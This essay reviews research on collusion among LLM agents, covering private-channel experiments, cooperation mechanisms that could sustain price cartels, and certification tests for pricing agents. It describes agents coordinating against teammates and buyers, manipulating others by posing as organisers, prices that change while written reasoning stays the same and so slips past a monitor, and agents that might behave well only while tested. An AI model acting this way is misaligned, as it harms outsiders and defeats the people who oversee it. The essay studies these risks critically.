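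### A private channel for two ordinary agents

The main experiment in *Colosseum* gives two randomly chosen agents a private channel. Their instructions do not mention collusion and describe the private channel in the same way as the public one. In the control, the same team faces the same problem with only the public channel. In a prompted version, the researchers also tell the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

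To describe where an agent's loyalties lie, the researchers use a number λ between 0 and 1. An agent acts as if it were maximising

(1 − λ) × team's objective + λ × coalition's objective

An agent with λ = 0 works only for the team, and one with λ = 1 works only for the coalition. Collusion is unprompted when the instructions imply λ = 0 but the agent's behaviour suggests a higher value. The agents never calculate λ, and the researchers have to infer it from regret and the judge's ratings.

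They tested 19 models on ten randomly generated problems each. Without the prompt, coalition advantage rose above the control in 11 models, and the judge's score rose by at least one point in 2. With the prompt, each of these increases occurred in 15 models.

An increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the channel has an effect. If it had none, each model would still have about an even chance of showing some increase, so 11 or more would show one about a third of the time. Fifteen or more would do so only about 1% of the time, so the prompted result is much more convincing.

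The researchers' significance tests support the same conclusion. Across the 19 models, the unprompted channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19 and a one-sided p-value of 0.25. The judge's score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The channel clearly changed what the agents wrote, but the study did not establish that it increased coalition advantage. These results do not support the abstract's claim that most models have a propensity to collude under the probe, at least if colluding requires action.

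The paper also interprets the result in two incompatible ways. The main text concludes from the counts that unprompted agents mostly collude in a hidden way, through actions and without incriminating words. The appendix concludes from the averages that unprompted collusion occurs mostly in words. Different thresholds probably explain the contradiction. Any increase in coalition advantage counted, whereas the judge's score had to rise by a full point. The averages are the better guide because a typical rise of half a point is easy to detect across 19 models, but few individual models would reach a full point.

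Even the change in wording may not indicate collusion. The judge scores whether collusion occurred on a scale where 1 means very weak hints and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. If scores started near zero, a rise of half a point could mean only that two agents with a private channel used it to cooperate. In one unprompted private message, an agent claims a task that suits it, recommends another task to its partner and adds "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" A prompted agent instead proposes to keep nudging the others towards the heavy work.

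The researchers found a significant gain in actions only for GPT-4.1-mini, which they had picked for its large effect. Over 50 problems, the channel raised the model's coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30.

### Plans without gains, and gains without plans

The judge's ratings did not show which models' agents gained most. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the two changes was −0.24 without the prompt and −0.14 with it. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but with so few models, a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

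*Colosseum* uses "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but then often choose ordinary actions. Agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct did this when the researchers told them to collude. The researchers then let the colluders choose first, in case other agents had been taking the good tickets before them. The colluders' regret did not fall significantly, so they had been passing up better choices that were open to them.

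Other colluders did carry out their plans and ended up worse off. The researchers taught some coalitions to pose as organisers whose advice took priority, and others to present selfish choices as favours. In the worst cases, these tactics multiplied the coalition's regret by 2.65 and 2.77, because both colluders went for the same attractive ticket. Their messages made their intentions plain, but the harm fell mainly on the colluders.

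Colluders may also lack the power to carry out a plan. In a simulated group of hospitals, one agent distributed supplies and the others ran departments. Coalitions with a covert aim had a regret of at most 0.08 (on a scale from 0 to 1) if they included the supplier, and at least 0.2 if they included only departments. If a test put a collusive pair in two minor departments, evaluators could easily conclude that the pair was harmless.

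Gains without incriminating messages are harder to interpret. The agents may have hidden their plan or had no need to discuss it. They may also have benefited from better teamwork, as A and B did when they avoided a duplicate claim, or from an outsider's mistake. If the judge flags nothing, that doesn't settle the question, because its scores may depend partly on writing style. The scores did not change for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose messages were short and direct, but rose for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose agents wrote at length. In one log, a Claude agent listed its skills and the cost of each ticket, then suggested that a colleague take the one that suited it better, as a good teammate would.

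Three people checked the judge by rating 36 conversations on the same three questions. The judge's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67), but less well on tampering (0.37) and deception (0.42). The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the judge and individual annotators, and conclude that the judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as an annotator did. But on tampering, the judge scored 0.42 against the consensus of two annotators, while the third annotator scored 0.66. With only 36 conversations, a gap of that size could be real even if it isn't statistically significant.

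A monitor can also reduce collusion without being able to recognise it. In another experiment, the researchers had a language model read the private channel and report suspicious coordination to the whole team. With GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, this cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. But the researchers had told the monitor to flag any private agreement about who would take which ticket, whether or not the messages mentioned effects on others. It would presumably have reported harmless teammates just as readily, but the experiment could not show this because every pair had been told to collude.

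### What the experiments leave out

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication, because a private channel lets agents send more messages as well as secret ones. A channel of the same capacity that the whole team can read would control for this. If coalition advantage rose equally with both channels, extra communication would be enough to explain the increase. The fair tools in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* served a similar purpose.

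The simplicity of the tasks is another limit. Each has an explicit objective and a score that the researchers can divide among the agents. The agents make their choices only once, so memory, delayed effects and retaliation play no part, although price collusion depends heavily on them. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model. The researchers also knew which agents formed the coalition because they had set up the channel, whereas an operator looking for collusion in a real team would have to find the coalition first. The researchers did not measure whether the agents recognised that they were in a test.

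### Crossing instructions with harm

Comparing prompted with unprompted runs helps separate agents' ability to coordinate from their willingness, but it does not show whether they coordinate less when doing so harms outsiders. Testing that requires a second comparison, in which the agents' task stays the same and only the harm to outsiders is removed.

The worked example can provide both versions. In the harmful version, C and D earn 9 for a short ticket and 4 for a long one, so they lose when A and B take the short tickets. The harmless version swaps these two figures. A and B still gain 1 each by taking the short tickets and must agree on who takes which, but C and D now prefer the long ones. The team scores 34, the highest possible, when A and B take the short tickets.

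Running each version with and without an instruction to A and B to put their joint reward first gives four conditions:

| | Outsiders lose if A and B coordinate | Outsiders do not lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B have the instruction | Whether they can collude | Whether they can coordinate at all |
| A and B have only their ordinary task | Whether they tend to collude | Whether they tend to coordinate anyway |

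The tester would record how often A and B end up with both short tickets. The next table gives invented results for four pairs of agents.

| Pair | Instructed, outsiders lose | Instructed, no loss | Uninstructed, outsiders lose | Uninstructed, no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 88% | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| Indifferent | 88% | 90% | 74% | 75% |
| Unskilled | 20% | 22% | 8% | 9% |
| Unwilling to harm | 15% | 90% | 5% | 75% |

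A test with only harmless tasks would rate the selective and indifferent pairs as equally good teammates. The harmful version shows that the indifferent pair coordinates just as often when doing so harms others. The unskilled pair rarely takes the short tickets from C and D, but it rarely coordinates in any condition, so its low rate is little evidence of unwillingness and might rise if the agents became more capable. The selective pair coordinates well on harmless tasks but holds back when coordinating would harm someone, even when instructed to go ahead. That pattern would be the strongest evidence that an agent distinguishes cooperation from collusion.

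This interpretation would depend on several details of the test. Simple programs should play C and D and choose last, so that A and B face the same practical problem in both versions. A and B need to see what C and D stand to earn, since they can't show that they want to avoid a loss they don't know about. The instruction should have the same wording in both versions and leave out the phrase "secret coalition", which the prompts in *Colosseum* use and which might lead the agents to refuse or to act out a role. Runs without a side channel would show how often A and B get both short tickets by chance.

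The ordinary task also affects what a low rate shows. If A and B are told to maximise the team's score, they are following that instruction when they leave the short tickets to C and D in the harmful version. A low rate would then show that they follow their objective, but might not show how they treat outsiders. In a second set of uninstructed runs, testers should tell each agent only to earn as much as it can, as in the pricing experiments, so that any restraint could not come from the assigned objective.

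Instructed runs are also an imperfect model of collusion that arises without instructions. Rose and colleagues used agents instructed to collude to train detectors on activations, the numerical states inside a model as it processes text. On four models, the best detectors almost perfectly separated colluding from innocent runs in a card game with hidden signals, where the collusion was also instructed. They transferred only partly to settings in which agents had begun to collude without instructions. The two kinds of collusion may therefore look different inside the model, and a monitor that works on instructed runs may not work on uninstructed ones.

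Such a test would need far more runs than the 19-model comparison used. The gain for GPT-4.1-mini was about 0.29 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a tester would need roughly 95 problems per model, each run with and without the private channel. With ten problems, the effect would have to be about one standard deviation for the same chance of detection. Detecting a difference of 0.29 standard deviations between the harmful and harmless versions would take about 190 problems per version, or fewer if results on the same problem were similar in both.

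## Can cooperative skills be strengthened without making collusion easier?

A test that could distinguish selective agents from indifferent ones would help developers choose among existing agents. Developers also decide which skills to train, and marketplace operators decide what agents can do in their marketplaces. Both could try to favour cooperation that benefits people widely over skills that help any group pursue its own ends.

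### The case for selective development

The proposal applies differential technology development, the idea that the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses cars as an example, since road deaths depend partly on whether seat belts or fast cars come first. Researchers following this principle would work first on skills that mostly protect people and delay those that mostly add to the danger.

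In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early research agenda for the field, Dafoe and colleagues warned that agents can use cooperative skill to exclude others, that some cooperative capabilities are close to coercive ones, and that learning to cooperate may be hard to separate from learning to coerce and compete. By March 2022 the field was discussing how to measure selective, or differential, progress. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) lists a seminar by Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin on why to pursue such progress and how to measure it.

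Nobody yet knows how far cooperative skills can be strengthened without also making collusion easier. The Cooperative AI Foundation invites research proposals on this question, including whether particular capabilities help or harm cooperation on balance. The foundation says in its course that the question has no clear answer yet. In practice, researchers weigh the risks whenever they choose a project or decide whether to publish.

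Selective development could also target agents' goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds a project, led by Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk, on how models acquire goals such as spite. The project examines whether a model is more likely to acquire such a goal during reinforcement learning (training by reward) if its training data contain more behaviour that fits the goal. If so, developers could make agents less spiteful by changing the data. That might prevent some conflicts, but agents could still collude, since sellers can fix prices without being spiteful.

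### The case against

Opponents can reply that theory of mind and commitment are too general to develop selectively, because helpful and harmful uses draw on the same skills. Companies also want these skills. A firm will pay more for a purchasing agent that sees through a bluff and gets suppliers to trust its offers. *Cooperative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that these skills are potentially dangerous but points out that others are developing them outside the field anyway, and so sees the field's job as studying them and steering their use. Commercial demand also limits what researchers can achieve by holding back, since companies will develop skills that customers pay for even if those researchers don't help.

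Institutions leave more room for choice because somebody designs them, but they are dual-use too. Four factories can keep a river clean by agreeing that any of them that dumps waste must pay the others, and four sellers can use the same kind of contract to keep prices high by penalizing price cuts.

### Changing the rules of the game

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, left the agents' skills and goals alone and changed the rules under which they met. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, telling each to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

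- The Prisoner's Dilemma.
- A public goods game, in which three players can each pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally.
- A trust game, in which an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner who may keep the returns.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number and the lower one earns a bonus.

When the agents played once, with no further rules, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the only one that cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it kept its money in about 80% of cases.

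The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players met again and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a mediator decide for them, following a published plan that depended on which other players had also delegated. Under contracting, players agreed on payments that depended on what each player did. For mediation and contracting, every player proposed a mediator or contract, and all voted on which to use.

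The table gives the average score, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
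| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracting | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These models seemed uncooperative in single-round games but cooperated much of the time when they expected to meet again. Sellers who set prices every day also expect to meet again, so defection in a single-round game is poor evidence that an agent won't collude on prices.

### Why contracts and mediators did best

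Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms if the agents are patient enough and, for reputation, can see the fuller record. So the differences in the table must come from how well the models used the mechanisms. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand.

A contract changes the payoffs openly. In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner earns nothing. If the players agree that a lone defector pays its partner 2, the defector's payoff drops from 3 to 1 and the partner's rises from 0 to 2. Each player then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither has to guess the other's intentions.

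One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, because the agents could vote for it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did. Mediation scored lower than contracting mainly because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to let the winning mediator decide for them.

The reputation mechanism required more interpretation, and 58% of the models' explanations under it mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Tewolde warns that the ranking compares particular versions of each mechanism. A reputation system with an agreed standard of good conduct might do better, and the vote may partly explain why contracts and mediators succeeded.

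### Would the mechanisms work for a cartel?

The benchmark already includes a pricing game, the Traveler's Dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues describe in an appendix as two sellers who each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. If both charge 5, each earns 5, but a seller who alone drops to 4 earns 6. The incentive to undercut continues until both charge 2, where neither can gain by changing its price.

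The benchmark counts two prices of 5 as full cooperation and has no buyers, so it repeats the mistake of scoring a market by the sellers' combined profits. The average payoff rose from 2.2 without a mechanism to 3.1 with repetition, 4.0 with mediation and 4.1 with contracts, while both kinds of reputation left it at about 2.1. Repetition, mediation and contracts can therefore solve a cartel's problem of keeping its members from undercutting each other. The results don't show whether the agents would knowingly fix prices, because the prompts gave them only numbers and never mentioned prices.

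A suitable contract is easy to write. If the cheaper seller has to pay the more expensive one 3, a seller that drops its price from 5 to 4 ends up with 3 instead of 5. Neither seller can then do better than charging 5, whatever the other charges.

The theorem also applies to cartels, because it covers any outcome that every player strictly prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. If prices come in whole cents, that includes the joint-monopoly price in the four-seller market as well as the outcome in which four factories all filter their waste.

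If the buyers were also players in the game, the theorem would no longer guarantee the high price, because buyers prefer the competitive one. If a contract also needed the buyers' consent, the sellers could not afford to compensate them for agreeing to the high price, because the buyers would lose more from it than the sellers would gain.

Who could realistically protect the buyers depends on the mechanism.

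| Mechanism | How sellers could use it | Who could prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Each answers a price cut with one of its own | A platform that hides rivals' past prices, or a new seller |
| Reputation | They keep a record of who undercuts | Buyers, if only they can write the ratings |
| Mediation | They let one program set all their prices | An authority that has to approve the program's plan |
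| Contracting | A seller that undercuts pays the others | Buyers with a veto, or whoever enforces the payments |

Repetition is the hardest to block, because sellers can keep trading without anyone's permission. A platform can hide a rival's past prices from sellers, but buyers need to see current prices, and a seller can see them too by posing as a buyer.

Shared pricing software resembles mediation. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), the department alleged that the software unlawfully used competitively sensitive data. For a regulator, the mediators in *CoopEval* have the advantage of publishing their whole plan in advance.

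Contracts depend on enforcement, and courts do not enforce agreements to fix prices, so a cartel normally has to police itself. An agent platform that automatically carried out any payment its users agreed on would remove that need, unless its operator also refused to enforce price-fixing agreements.

Giving a veto to everyone who might lose would go too far, because a firm that would lose customers to a better offer could then block it. Someone still has to decide which losses count, which again requires choosing a baseline. I think this favors giving the decision to a regulator or platform operator who has to state the baseline openly.

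The simulated selection also strengthens the opponents' point about markets. Tewolde welcomes the finding that selection favours cooperation under these mechanisms, but in the price game, selection raised the average payoff to 5.0 under repetition, mediation and contracting. If firms copy whichever pricing agents earn the most, they may end up with those best at keeping prices high.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can turn into collusion when agents disregard others' interests, and Tewolde reports ongoing work on whether the mechanisms help agents collude in ways that harm third parties. He also proposes "mechanism cards", which would state what a mechanism guarantees, how it performed in tests and which safety failures researchers observed. A card for contracting would be much more useful if it reported the buyers' losses in a price game alongside the players' gains.

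### Separating promises from threats

Commitment can also be misused to coerce others. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, leads a project on the capabilities that let AI systems do this. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave it 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025 and 2026. The project starts from the problem that some of these capabilities, such as making credible commitments, are also essential for cooperation. It aims to find practical ways to measure the capabilities and to model the risk at different levels of capability. A limited search found no published results from the project, though some may exist.

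A measure of credibility alone would not separate the two uses, because an agent whose promises to pay are believed will also be believed when it threatens to publish stolen records. It might help to measure whether an agent can bind itself without the other side's consent. The contracts in *CoopEval* take effect only if all players accept them. A company would accept a contract that binds its supplier to deliver, but it has no reason to accept one that binds a blackmailer to carry out a threat.

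A platform could offer agents binding commitments that require the consent of the party they are aimed at. This would support many promises while giving little help to extortion. It would not prevent price-fixing, because the sellers all consent and the buyers are outside the contract. It also would not stop agents from binding themselves by other means, such as by giving stolen records to a program that publishes them on a fixed date.

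### Certifying agents before they set prices

Where cooperative skills can't be separated from those that enable collusion, regulators could restrict how firms use them. The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that reasoning agents should have to pass a behavioural test before making decisions that affect markets. Developers could then make an agent as good at predicting others as they liked, provided that it priced competitively.

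The argument depends on a gap in the law, which largely permits tacit collusion. According to the paper, this is because people find such collusion hard to sustain without talking. When they talk, they leave emails and messages that investigators can use as evidence. The paper claims that reasoning agents can collude without such evidence appearing in the firm's instructions or the agents' written reasoning.

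Its experiments used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in the usual two-seller market. When told only to maximise profit, and starting near the competitive price of 1.47, the agents charged 1.67 on average and reached a profit index of 0.44. Telling them to avoid collusion raised the average price to 1.90 and lowered profits, though such instructions worked better on GPT-5.4.

To test whether the agents' reasoning reveals collusion, the researchers changed the agents' behaviour by altering the model's internal activations. They compared the activations as the model reasoned at 50 moments after which a market became much more collusive and 50 after which it became much more competitive. The difference gave them a steering vector, a set of numbers that they could add to the activations while the model wrote. Steering towards competition lowered the average price to 1.49 and the profit index to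 0.01, while steering towards collusion raised them to 1.77 and 0.78. Yet a model that read the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and a panel of seven such judges tracked the change no better.

This is good evidence that an agent's prices can change without a visible change in its written reasoning. It is weaker evidence that written reasoning is useless for catching ordinary collusion, because the researchers created the mismatch by altering the model. When they instead told agents to collude, the written reasoning changed noticeably.

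### What the certificate would cover

The paper sets out what a test would need but doesn't design a full one. The test markets must stay off the internet and change often, so that developers can't train for them. Examiners should judge agents by their prices and profits and ignore what they say about their intentions. An agent would also have to price near the competitive level. A low profit index would not be enough, since the agents told to avoid collusion had a low index while charging buyers more.

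Each agent would face copies of itself, sellers known to collude, and sellers known to compete. The certificate would apply to one fixed prompt template, and adding instructions, training the model further, or changing its activations would void it. A narrow certificate might cover one product in one region, while a broad one would cover many uses of a model.

Agents might also recognise the test and price competitively only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions during inspections. The paper treats written reasoning as unreliable, so it suggests checking the model's activations for signs that it recognises the test, and steering the model to behave as if it were already deployed.

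Steering is also the paper's most promising remedy. It still worked in markets with three sellers, at other price levels and, using vectors built from the same examples, on larger models from another family. But like the skills it is meant to control, steering is dual-use, because reversing the sign of the vector turns a competitive agent into a collusive one. The owner would have a reason to reverse it, since even without steering, sellers with the ordinary profit instruction earned about 23% more than competing sellers would. The paper therefore says that a certified intervention must be difficult to reverse.

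### Objections to certification

A simple simulated market may be a poor guide to real ones, which have more sellers, changing costs and uncertain demand. When the researchers added random changes in demand of up to 50%, the profit index stayed at about 0.46. They also argue that real markets have features that make collusion easier, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. This is plausible for some markets, but Keppo and colleagues found that coordination weakened with more than three sellers.

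The paper adds that nobody can measure collusion exactly in a real market, because the demand function is unknown, and that rejecting simulations would therefore leave regulators with nothing. That is a fair reply to someone who rejects simulations altogether. But because the demand function is unknown, an examiner also can't fully check whether a test market resembles the one where the agent will work.

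Another objection is that certification holds machines to a stricter standard than people, since a human manager may lawfully watch a rival's prices and follow them. The paper answers that the law tolerates this only because such collusion is difficult and unstable among humans, and that the reason for tolerating it disappears if agents make it easy. This answer is sound if agents collude easily, but how easily they did so varied a great deal between the models Lee tested.

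Existing law might also be enough without certification. Courts can infer coordination from market data, and California recently passed a law that helps plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. The paper argues that high prices often have innocent causes, so judging by outcomes alone would punish some lawful firms and miss some colluding ones. Certification has an advantage because an examiner who builds the test market knows the competitive price and can rule out the innocent causes.

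Others think certification is premature and would prefer to let firms deploy agents gradually while regulators monitor them. The paper replies that monitoring fails if violations leave no evidence. It says less about cost, though if every change to a prompt cancels the certificate, a small shop that adjusts its agent's instructions each month would need to have it retested each month.

An agent's history can change its behavior, as it did for Cahyono's code checkers, so a certificate could also go out of date even if the prompt stays the same. Longer tests would help, as would retesting agents with the memories they have built up in use.

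The proposal is too narrow because it covers only agents that reason in words, which leaves out the trial-and-error algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied. The proposed price tests don't require the seller to be a language model, so regulators could apply them to any program that sets prices.
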